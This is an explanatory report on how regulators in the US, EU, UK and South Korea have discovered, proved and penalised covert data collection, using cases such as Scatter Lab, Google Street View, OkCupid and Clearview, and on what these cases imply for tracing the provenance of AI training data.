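# What enforcement against covert data collection teaches about governing AI training data provenance

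## What is covert data collection, and what does it have to do with AI training data?

In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900. Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, whose users submitted their own conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk, in Science of Love's case in return for dating advice. The company used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 people, to train Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It did not remove names, phone numbers or addresses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Iruda selected its replies from 100 million real messages by women in their twenties. The Korea Times (2021) reported that the practice came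 to light after the chatbot began giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

Scatter Lab maintained that it had consent because users had accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development" when they logged in. The PIPC ruled that users could not foresee a chatbot from those words, so the clause fell short of explicit consent and the company had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

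Covert data collection means gathering or passing on data without telling the people concerned, or in breach of what the collector told them. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea have pursued companies for it for about two decades. It matters for AI because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, learn from other people's writing, pictures and speech. Such material makes up much of a model's training corpus, which is all the data used to train it, including data used before and after the main training run. To judge whether the developer obtained this material properly, an outsider needs its provenance, which is the record of where each item came from, how the developer obtained it and under what permission.

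Reconstructing the provenance of training data after the fact is slow. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), lawyers and AI specialists traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections popular for fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour. Named datasets like these are easier to trace than the billions of uncatalogued web documents that make up most of a training corpus.

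### Three kinds of secrecy

Companies sometimes collect people's data without their knowledge. The Korean mobile wallet Kakao Pay sent data on 40 million users to the Chinese payments company Alipay, which used it to build customer scores for Apple Pay. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the users received no notice and gave no consent.

Scatter Lab's users knew the company had their messages, because they had submitted them, but they did not know it was using them to train a chatbot. In cases like this, only the purpose is hidden, and a dispute usually depends on how a reasonable person would read a line in the terms of service.

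A developer can also train on publicly available material without disclosing it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. The sample included 27 "open-weight" entries, models that anyone can download but whose training data and code mostly stay private. One of the 27 met the criterion that requires a developer to name its five largest public datasets. Meta listed its sources and their proportions for the first Llama model in 2023 but published no equivalent list for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. Islam and Zaman note that a failed criterion shows a gap in the documents and does not establish deliberate withholding. Their sample also excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude.

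Strictly, only the hidden taking and the hidden purpose count as covert data collection. A hidden source is a gap in provenance that may not wrong anyone by itself, but it makes the other two very hard to find. Someone who does not know that a developer used a particular forum has no reason to ask whether their own posts were used to train the model, and a regulator has no reason to investigate.

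### How a developer assembles a training corpus

Training corpora typically run from 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Anthropic, in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, both selected the largest size band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens.

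Developers start with the open web. Most of them draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion pages that grows by three to five billion a month and leaves out pages behind a login. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. For each page, a crawler stores an address and a date. The address identifies the site where the crawler found the text, but not who wrote it, whom it describes, or whether the site copied it from somewhere else, so the record of origin is incomplete before any processing begins. Site owners can turn crawlers away with a file named robots.txt, which both companies say their crawlers respect (Anthropic adds "where appropriate"), but people described on someone else's page have no such control.

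Developers also buy or license data. Anthropic reports commercial licences for text and images, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report other private datasets from third parties, none of which they name. OpenAI describes its own as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". The developer presumably has a contract and so knows who sold the data, but it may not know whether the seller obtained the data honestly. The public doesn't see the contract or know who the seller is.

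AI companies also train on their users' data. OpenAI may train on what individuals do in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions when a user submits feedback or otherwise allows it. This data has the best provenance because the company holds the account behind each conversation. Any secrecy is about what the data is used for, as it was at Scatter Lab.

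Some developers have also trained on unauthorised copies. In June 2025 the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic, a US copyright suit by book authors, found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic's 2026 summary lists "acquired physical texts" among its sources. OpenAI uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help screen out websites, but because this method filters by site, it will miss a pirated chapter on an ordinary blog.

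A growing share of training data is text that other models wrote. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with internal and third-party models that it does not name. This breaks the record of origin, because nothing links a sentence from GPT-5.4 to the documents GPT-5.4 learned from. Developers can limit the problem by generating text from known sources. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a dataset of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens built from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. But developers can also include model-written text without knowing it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil language model, reports that an audit found two public datasets in the model's training mix that frontier models had written, although the project's own rules kept such models' answers out of training. One was a Tamil translation of a dataset named Alpaca.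 Its page gave a licence that permits commercial use, while the English original has a non-commercial licence and its creators ask for research use only.

Frontier developers say they filter the data they gather and remove duplicates, but they publish no counts, so the best view of this processing comes from an open model. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pool that began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, length, stray symbols, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion, deleting near-copies to 9.8 billion, and trimming repeated passages to 9.7 billion.

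Removing duplicates is the step most likely to make a surviving source record wrong. When several pages had nearly the same text, the Olmo team kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a newspaper article that a content farm copied years later may survive only under the farm's address. The problem gets worse when developers build on one another's datasets. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined three popular collections that all descend from Common Crawl, and had to delete 11.6% of its pool as duplicates, most of them shared between those three. Smaller and better-kept fields have the same problem. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of medical scans, describes how repeated merging weakens or breaks the link between a scan and its origin, so curators typically remove duplicates without knowing which scans someone has reused.

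Mixing is the last step. The Olmo team sorted its web documents into 480 groups by topic and quality, drew more heavily on the better ones, and repeated some sources, so 137 billion tokens of code became 409 billion in the final mix. Even this team, which publishes its data, describes the released mix as a reconstruction of what its training runs sampled. The model receives only tokens, without the web addresses of their sources.

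### The enforcers and their tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main enforcer in the United States. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. HaystackID's *FTC's OkCupid action reframes AI training data as a consumer protection issue* explains how this test applied when the dating site OkCupid passed users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai, contrary to its privacy policy. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Deception suits cases where a company broke a promise to its own users. It does not suit web crawling well, because a crawler's operator has usually promised nothing to the people whose words it copies. In those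 cases the FTC would have to prove injury.

A company can breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) without breaking a promise. Harte (2025) explains in *AI Systems and Legitimate Interests under the GDPR* that a company must handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and needs one of the regulation's legal bases, of which consent is only one. The company must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, a duty known as accountability. This duty could be hard to meet for a training corpus, because a developer that cannot tell whose data it holds, or where it came from, will struggle to demonstrate compliance.

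Each EU country has a data protection authority to enforce these rules, and the authority where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. For many of the largest technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic give Dublin addresses on their public summaries. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the national authorities together and issues common opinions. The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR and its own regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office. The European Commission is responsible for the AI Act, including its public summaries.

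South Korea's PIPC applies a law that relies more on consent. In the Scatter Lab case, it required explicit consent that matched the actual use of the data. It also polices transfers abroad, and it fined Kakao Pay for sending users' data to Alipay.

### Legitimate interests

AI developers cannot get consent from everyone who has written on the web, so in Europe most rely on another legal basis, "legitimate interests", which lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a good enough reason. This basis matters most where the developer has no direct relationship with the people concerned (Velli, 2024). To rely on it, a company must identify its interest, show that the processing is necessary to achieve it, and check that people's fundamental rights do not override it (Euronews, 2024).

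In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) accepted that training can meet the legitimate interests test. It told national authorities to assess necessity by looking at how much personal data a developer uses and whether that amount is proportionate, and left them to do the balancing case by case. The policy think tank CIPL (2025) goes further in arguing that legitimate interests is often the most appropriate ground for AI training. Regulators can still push back. LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025) records how LinkedIn, after talks with the DPC, cut back its plan to train on European members' data and added protections for minors and clearer notices.

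People have a right to object to this kind of processing, and the balancing step is supposed to reflect what they would reasonably expect. But these protections do little for someone who doesn't know that a crawler copied their old blog.

EU governments now want to settle the question in the developers' favour. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would write legitimate interests into the GDPR as a legal basis for AI development. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the balancing test would stay and the right to object would cover all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data, such as health records, could enter a corpus only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group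 noyb attacked the vote as "digital expropriation". The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

### The remedies

When an enforcer finds a breach, or wants to prevent one, it has seven main tools:

- A fine takes money from the company, as the PIPC's did from Scatter Lab.
- A data deletion order makes the company erase what it obtained unlawfully.
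- Algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion, extends that order to the models and algorithms built from the data.
- A consent decree is a settlement that an agency or court makes binding, with duties that last for years. The FTC's own version is a consent order.
- An audit brings in outsiders to examine the company's conduct. The assessments that consent decrees usually require are periodic reports by an outside firm, and often narrower.
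- Supervision before training lets a data protection authority question a company's plans before any data goes into a model.
- A disclosure law makes developers publish where their data came from, in more or less detail.

Lawmakers and regulators devised most of these for companies that kept personal data in databases, where an official could ask to see a record and order its removal. Enforcers also need technical tools to deal with trained models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying what data a model was trained on and carrying out model disgorgement among the field's unsolved problems.

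## How have regulators discovered and proved hidden collection?

Privacy regulators are seldom the first to notice hidden collection. Journalists revealed that OkCupid had transferred photos to Clarifai and that Clearview AI had copied billions of pictures of faces from the web. A newspaper and later a former employee revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. South Korea's financial regulator came across Kakao Pay's transfers to Alipay during an inspection, and the PIPC then took up the case. Other cases began with complaints, or with researchers who recorded network traffic from outside the company.

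### Google Street View

In 2007 Google began sending out cars to photograph streets for its maps, eventually in thirty countries, according to *FCC Investigation of Google Street View*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC. The cars also carried antennas that picked up Wi-Fi signals. Google wanted the name and hardware number of each network because a phone can work out where it is by recognising the networks around it.

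On 27 April 2010 Google told data protection authorities and the public that its Street View cars recorded nothing people sent over Wi-Fi networks. About a week later the data protection authority in Hamburg asked to audit the Wi-Fi data, which prompted Google to check. On 14 May Google (2010) withdrew its statement because the cars had been storing "payload data", the content of what people send and receive, from networks without passwords. Google explained that it would mostly have collected fragments, since the cars kept moving and their equipment changed channel about five times a second. It took the cars off the road and stopped using them to collect Wi-Fi data. EPIC later told American regulators that the collection might never have been discovered without the German authorities.

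Google's admission did not establish what the fragments contained. In July 2010 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada sent two technicians to Google's offices in Mountain View, California, to examine the Canadian data. Their automated search found 787 email headers and 678 phone numbers. These counts were rough because such a search picks up irrelevant strings and misses real ones. The technicians then checked only five examples of each type by hand, to avoid reading more private messages than necessary. They found complete emails, a username and password that someone had emailed to other people, and a list of named individuals with their addresses and medical conditions. They could not determine whether the data included credit card numbers, because it contained too many other numbers of the same length.

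The technicians could do this work only because Google still had the data. Ireland's authority had asked Google to delete the Irish data on the day of the admission, and Google did so that weekend in front of an independent witness. After that, nobody could examine what the cars had recorded in Ireland. The Canadian commissioner reminded Google that it had to consider the laws of evidence before it deleted anything from Canada. A regulator that orders a developer to delete a training corpus would face the same conflict, because deletion protects people but also destroys evidence.

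Finding out whether Google had meant to collect the data took longer. Google said in 2010 that an engineer had written the code in 2006 for an experiment, and that the Street View project had reused it without wanting the extra data. The Canadian investigators learned that the engineer had included the lines that collected payload data because he thought the data might be useful to Google one day. His design document mentioned "superficial privacy implications", but he did not send it to the company lawyer who was supposed to review it. Google told the investigators that he had not discussed the matter with his manager.

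The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry in October 2010 and got a different account. TechRadar's *FCC claims Google employees knew of Street View's data collection* quotes the FCC's finding that the engineer told two colleagues on the project, one of them a senior manager, about collecting payload data. Street View staff also had wide access to his design document as early as 2007, although the managers all said they had not known. The public learned this in April 2012, when Google released the full report after the FCC had published a heavily redacted one. EPIC reads the full version as proof that Google intercepted the data on purpose. The managers' denials could be true if they had never read the document, but that would not explain the denial by the senior manager the engineer told.

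The penalties were small and came late. The FCC considered a charge under the Communications Act but found no precedent for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*. Instead it fined Google $25,000 for obstructing the inquiry by delaying its search for emails, failing to identify employees and declining to verify that its answers were complete. EPIC notes that the FCC never examined the payload data itself. The FTC and the Justice Department closed their inquiries without a penalty. France's data protection authority fined Google €100,000, the most it had ever imposed.

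In March 2013 Google agreed to pay $7 million to 38 US states and the District of Columbia. Hunton's *Google Enters into Multi-State Wi-Fi Settlement* records that Google also had to delete the data, and to give notice and get consent before collecting any more. The next month the Hamburg authority, whose request had started the case, fined Google €145,000. According to Inside Privacy's *Google Fined by German Data Protection Authority Over WiFi Data Collection*, German law allowed at most €150,000 for a negligent breach.

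### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of Clarifai, wanted pictures of faces to train his company's facial-recognition models. He wrote to a co-founder of OkCupid that the dating site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that OkCupid's president and its chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer. Clarifai got access to nearly three million photos, along with the users' demographic details and locations. It paid nothing and provided no service in return, and the two companies signed no agreement that limited what Clarifai could do with the data.

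The FTC nearly discovered the transfer soon after it happened. In November 2014, as part of an unrelated inquiry, it sent OkCupid a formal demand for information. The company answered that it shared users' personal information with outsiders only after combining it with other users' data or making it anonymous, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Match Grp* (2023). The FTC closed that inquiry in 2015. A regulator that relies on a company's written answers about its data, as it would under most disclosure rules, can miss a transfer even when it asks nearly the right question.

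The transfer stayed hidden until July 2019, when the New York Times asked OkCupid's owner, Match Group, to comment on a remark by Clarifai's founder. By the end of that month, Match had finished an internal investigation and demanded in writing that Clarifai destroy any OkCupid photos it had copied and anything it had made from them. OkCupid told users who asked that any implication that it had released their information to Clarifai "is false".

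The newspaper's report led the FTC to open an investigation, but it took the agency years to get Match's internal documents. In March 2020 it issued a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, and by the end of May Match had handed over about 600 pages. FTC staff wanted the messages in which Match had worked out its response to the newspaper, but Match withheld them as confidential legal material. It argued in part that, under company policy, any press question about privacy could lead to litigation, so the papers it prepared in reply had legal protection. The FTC complained that Match was withholding "nearly every responsive internal communication" (quoted in the National Law Review, 2022).

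In 2021 FTC staff questioned five current or former Match employees and officers, and Match produced a list of 271 documents it was withholding in whole or in part. In May 2022 the FTC sued to obtain 136 of them. Match asked the judge to keep most of the case file secret and to let it search for evidence that the FTC had sued for an improper purpose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused both requests in May 2023 but did not yet rule on the documents. The FTC says it eventually enforced its demand in court, and it accuses Match and OkCupid of trying to obstruct the investigation.

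The FTC filed its complaint together with a settlement on 30 March 2026. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal information. The order lasts 20 years from the date a judge enters it. For the first ten years, the companies must keep records and tell the FTC about changes in their structure, but they owe only one routine compliance report, after the first year. They neither admit nor deny the allegations. Press accounts that say the order lasts ten years have probably confused the reporting period with the full term.

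The companies paid no fine because the FTC cannot impose one for a first violation of this kind. The order also does not address the photos. Clarifai was not a defendant, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing, but it certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Reuters reports that on 16 April Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on the photos and had not passed the data on. These are the company's own claims, and the settlement does not provide for an outsider to check them.

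A lawsuit by an OkCupid user also failed. The user sued Clarifai under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans. According to the National Law Review, the judge dismissed the case because Clarifai had earned only seven cents from customers in Illinois, too little to give a court there authority over the company.

### Insiders and complaints

Insiders can reveal what a company does with data after collecting it, which is very hard to see from outside. In July 2019 a contractor told The Guardian that he and others listened to recordings from Apple's voice assistant, Siri, to grade its responses. Some recordings captured medical consultations and couples having sex, often because Siri had switched on by accident. Apple suspended the programme within days, and later kept recordings for grading only from users who agreed. In 2020 one of the contractors, Thomas Le Bonniec, gave up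 his anonymity and wrote to European data protection authorities to ask why they had not acted. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation in October 2025, six years after the first report.

According to the FCC, at least two of the Street View engineer's colleagues knew about the payload data. They did not speak up, and Google told regulators in 2010 that no such data existed. A frontier developer's staff will usually know more than those colleagues did about how their company acquired a dataset, but outsiders cannot count on any of them to come forward.

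People complain when they notice something odd, so complaints depend on the collection leaving a visible trace. In September 2024, website owners asked on Meta's developer forum why its tracking code was trying to contact their visitors' phones. They got no explanation, and it took specialists with measuring equipment to find the answer the following year.

### Measuring network traffic

In June 2025 researchers from IMDEA Networks in Madrid, Radboud University and KU Leuven showed that Meta and the Russian search company Yandex had tracked people on Android phones by sending messages from web pages to apps through local ports, which are numbered channels for communication within a device. An Android app with ordinary internet access could listen on such a port without asking the user, and a web page could send to it.

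Meta's method began with the Meta Pixel, code that millions of websites include to measure their advertising. The pixel stores a cookie that identifies the visitor's browser but does not give a name. If the visitor was logged in to the Facebook or Instagram app on the same phone, the app listened in the background on a fixed set of ports. The pixel sent the cookie's value to the app, which forwarded it to Meta with the account's identity. Meta could then link a supposedly anonymous visit to a named person. Clearing cookies or browsing in private mode did not prevent this.

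Yandex moved data in the other direction. Its code on web pages requested device identifiers from the Yandex apps on the phone, then sent them to the company's servers. Yandex had done this since February 2017, and Meta had used its own method since September 2024.

The researchers ran the apps on test phones and recorded which ports the apps opened and what data arrived there. They then used an automated crawler to visit the 100,000 most popular websites and count how many tried to connect to those ports. When the crawler used a European address, Meta's code tried to connect on more than 15,000 sites, and on about three-quarters of those it did so before the visitor had consented to anything. The Meta Pixel stopped sending data to the ports on the day the researchers published. Meta described the matter as a possible miscommunication with Google about Google's rules and said it had paused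 the feature. Yandex denied using the data to identify people and said it would end the practice.

The traffic proved that the data left the browser and reached the apps. A regulator would still need documents or an inspection to establish what Meta or Yandex did with the data on their own servers.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, used a different test on the AI search engine Perplexity. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they had told its crawlers to stay away and had blocked them. Cloudflare registered several new domains, put pages on them, kept them out of every search engine and used robots.txt files to tell all crawlers to keep out. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers about their content. Nobody else had any reason to know that the pages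 existed, so Perplexity must have fetched them.

In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity used two crawlers. The first gave its real name and made 20 to 25 million requests a day. When a site blocked it, the second visited from other network addresses and identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Cloudflare put the second crawler's traffic at three to six million requests a day. It also tested ChatGPT, whose crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped.

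Perplexity replied that its assistant visits a page because a user has asked a question, as a browser does, and that this is not crawling. It also accused Cloudflare of attributing to it millions of requests that came from BrowserBase, a service that runs automated browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through the service.

The first part of this reply disputes what robots.txt covers, which the test sites cannot settle. The second part matters more as evidence, because Cloudflare identified the disguised crawler by patterns in its own traffic data, which outsiders cannot check. Cloudflare also sells tools that block AI crawlers. The test with the hidden sites is stronger evidence, since anyone could repeat it for a few dollars.

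Neither experiment shows that a page entered a training corpus. Perplexity could have fetched the pages, answered the question and thrown them away. To learn whether a text was used in training, an outsider has to test the finished model, which is much harder. Traffic measurement also works only while the collection is under way. It could reveal a developer's disguised crawler, but would miss a dataset the developer bought or a pirated library it downloaded once.

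### What the regulators had to prove

The FTC's case against OkCupid was based on the site's privacy policy, which listed who might receive personal information: service providers, business partners, companies in the same group and authorities with a legal demand. Anyone else could have it only if OkCupid told users and let them opt out. The FTC therefore had to show that Clarifai fit none of the listed categories, which it did partly by showing that there was no contract, payment or service between the two companies. The founders' investments and the email requesting the photos explained why OkCupid had handed them over anyway.

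If OkCupid had signed a contract with Clarifai, it could have argued that Clarifai was a business partner and that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. Contracts would matter as much for a training corpus, because a developer's agreement with a data supplier may be the only record of what the supplier said it had permission to sell.

The Street View investigators needed different evidence for each question. The disks showed what the cars had recorded, and the design document showed that the engineer had planned it. To find out who else knew, the FCC needed emails and interviews, and it met the most resistance when seeking them. The Canadian investigators reached the recorded content by inspection within about two months of opening their case. The FTC spent far longer arguing over Match's internal messages.

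Server logs are quick to examine, but they can misidentify visitors. A log records a visitor's network address, the time of the visit and the name the visitor's software gives. A crawler can give a false name, as Cloudflare alleged Perplexity's did.

The GDPR's accountability rule, which has applied since 2018, shifts much of the work of proof to the company. Most companies must keep a written record of their processing, including its purposes, the kinds of data and the recipients. A data protection authority can demand this record and other information, and can enter the company's premises. If a company cannot show what legal basis it had, the authority can treat that failure as a breach without having to find evidence of bad intent. Fines for breaking the GDPR's basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

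Canada's privacy commissioner had reasoned similarly about Street View. Canadian law requires a company to state its purpose before or when it collects personal information, and to collect no more than that purpose needs. Google admitted it had no purpose for the payload data. The commissioner found that this was enough to establish both breaches, even though investigators could not tell whether one engineer had made a mistake or Google's staff more generally paid too little attention to privacy.

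Missing records are less useful to the people whose data was processed than to regulators. In May 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an asylum seeker's electronic file, that failing to keep the required record does not by itself make the processing unlawful, and so does not give a person the right to have their data erased. The organisation must still be able to show that it had a legal basis. A developer with incomplete provenance records could therefore be fined but keep its corpus, provided it can defend legitimate interests as the legal basis for processing all of it.

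The accountability rule also depends on someone asking. Hamburg's authority asked to see the data itself, so Google had to examine it before replying, and the authority had its answer within days. An authority could make the same request of a frontier developer without first having evidence of a breach.

### How long the cases took

For each case, the table shows the time from the start of the hidden collection or use to the final order. Meta and Yandex stopped on their own after the researchers published, so their rows end there.

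| Case | Start | Discovery | Discovered by | Final order or end | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Street View | 2008 | May 2010 | Hamburg authority's audit request | April 2013, Hamburg fine | About 5 |
| Cambridge Analytica | 2014 | December 2015 | Newspaper, then a former employee in 2018 | July 2019, FTC settlement with Facebook | About 5 |
| OkCupid and Clarifai | September 2014 | July 2019 | Newspaper | March 2026, settlement filed | 11.5 |
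| Yandex local ports | February 2017 | 2025 | University researchers | June 2025, Yandex stopped | About 8 |
| Kakao Pay and Alipay | 2018 | 2024 | Financial regulator's inspection | January 2025, PIPC fine | About 7 |
| Scatter Lab | 2020 | January 2021 | Chatbot's own replies | April 2021, PIPC fine | About 1 |
| Meta local ports | September 2024 | 2025 | University researchers | June 2025, Meta stopped | Under 1 |

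Of the five cases that ended with a regulator's order or settlement, the median case took about five years. In the OkCupid and Kakao Pay cases, much of the time passed before discovery. In the Street View case, regulators knew within about two years and needed three more to finish. The Scatter Lab case went quickly because the company's chatbot repeated private messages to strangers, so the evidence was public from the start. The table omits undiscovered cases, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table shows.

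Developers replace frontier models much faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By the time it published its 2026 summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, it had already released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A five-year investigation of GPT-5's training corpus that began on the day of the model's release would end in August 2030. A case as slow as OkCupid's would run until early 2037.

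By then the developer would probably have retired the model, so an order to delete it would do the developer little harm. But developers can reuse a corpus for the next model, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text that its earlier models had written. A regulator acting five years late would have to trace the unlawful data through several generations of models, including some not trained on the original text. Even in the far simpler Clarifai case, the public does not know how widely the photos were used. The company did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long it had used them.

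## Why have so many penalties gone unpaid or been overturned?

European regulators have fined Clearview AI almost €100 million for copying photographs of people's faces, and it has paid nothing. The company is based in New York and says it has no customers in the EU, so the regulators have found no way to make it pay. OpenAI does have a European office, but a court in Rome annulled its €15 million fine in March 2026 because Italy's regulator no longer had jurisdiction to impose it.

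### Clearview's European fines

Clearview (a different company from Clarifai, which received OkCupid's photos) runs crawlers that copy pictures of faces from public websites and social media. Its software converts the geometry of each face into a set of numbers. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where Clearview found them. The company claimed to have more than 3 billion images when Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* began in May 2021. According to noyb, it now claims to have more than 60 billion.

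Privacy International complained about Clearview to the British and French authorities, and allied groups complained in Italy, Greece and Austria. All five authorities found that the company had broken the law. The Dutch authority reached the same conclusion in 2024.

| Country | Date of decision | Penalty | Order on data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' data | Unpaid |
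| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Delete UK residents' data | Still before the courts |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete data of people in Greece | Unpaid |
| France | October 2022 and April 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Delete data of people in France | Unpaid |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data | Criminal complaint by noyb |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations | Unpaid |

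The French authority, the CNIL, tried hardest to force compliance. In December 2021 it gave Clearview two months to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it had. When Clearview did not comply, the CNIL imposed the €20 million fine and repeated the order, adding a charge of €100,000 for each day past a new two-month deadline, as IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* records. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, and the CNIL charged it another €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of the daily charge.

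Clearview's fines in the four EU countries total €95.7 million, and the Dutch authority can add up to €5.1 million if the company ignores its orders. Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom that investigated the case with Italy's IrpiMedia, reported in April 2025 that Clearview had paid nothing.

Clearview did not contest these decisions. It filed no objection to the Dutch one and so lost the right to appeal, which makes the fine final under Dutch law. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over 'Illegal Database'* (2024). So far he has been right. A European authority can seize money or property in its own country, but it needs an American court's help to collect from a company in New York, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect other governments' fines. The Italian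 authority asked the FTC to help it formally notify Clearview, hoping that a US judge would then order the company to cooperate. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Guido Scorza of the Italian authority regretted that he had no international convention to use instead.

Since Clearview is out of reach, some Europeans have turned to the people who run it. In September 2024 Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch data protection authority, said the authority would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable and fine them. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) describes this as a next step if the company's fines cannot be collected.

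In Austria, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties to its fines, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. Prosecutors can pursue individuals and use EU-wide criminal procedures, and noyb says executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

Personal liability would give a manager a reason to care about a fine that the company can ignore, but only while the manager wants to visit Europe or owns something there. It can also come too late. Clearview ousted its founder and chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine*, so a case against him now would punish past decisions without putting pressure on the company's current managers.

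### The British appeal

The United Kingdom is the only European country where Clearview has contested its fine. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) proposed just over £17 million, then fined the company £7.55 million. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears the first appeal against ICO decisions, ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. It reasoned that Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities fall outside the scope of EU law and therefore of the GDPR. The tribunal did not decide whether Clearview had handled people's data lawfully.

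The ICO appealed and won in October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU countries have kept under their own control. It does not cover a private company just because its customers are governments.

The Upper Tribunal also explained why British law applies to a company with no British office. The GDPR covers foreign companies whose processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in its territory. Clearview argued that it monitored nobody, but the judges ruled that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can later profile a person counts as monitoring, even if no human is watching. The GDPR also applies when a company's processing relates to monitoring by a customer.

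This reading could affect AI developers, whose crawlers also collect and store personal data automatically. But the judges tied monitoring to techniques that profile a person, and a training corpus of general text, unlike a face database, is mostly not built for that. Whether crawling counts as monitoring matters most for a foreign developer that crawls British websites but has no British users. A developer that sells a chatbot in Britain falls under the law anyway, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services there.

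In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists Clearview's three grounds of appeal, as Privacy International presented them to the court. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour itself and that its processing relates to monitoring by its customers. It also argues that services to foreign states fall outside the law. Privacy International says the whole appeal fails if the judges find that Clearview does its own monitoring.

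Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). That may be partly a provenance problem, because a photo's web address does not show where the person in it lives. To be sure of deleting UK residents' faces, Clearview might have to delete many other people's too.

No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. Even if Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which must decide for the first time whether the company broke the law and whether the fine the ICO imposed four and a half years ago was justified.

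### The American settlement

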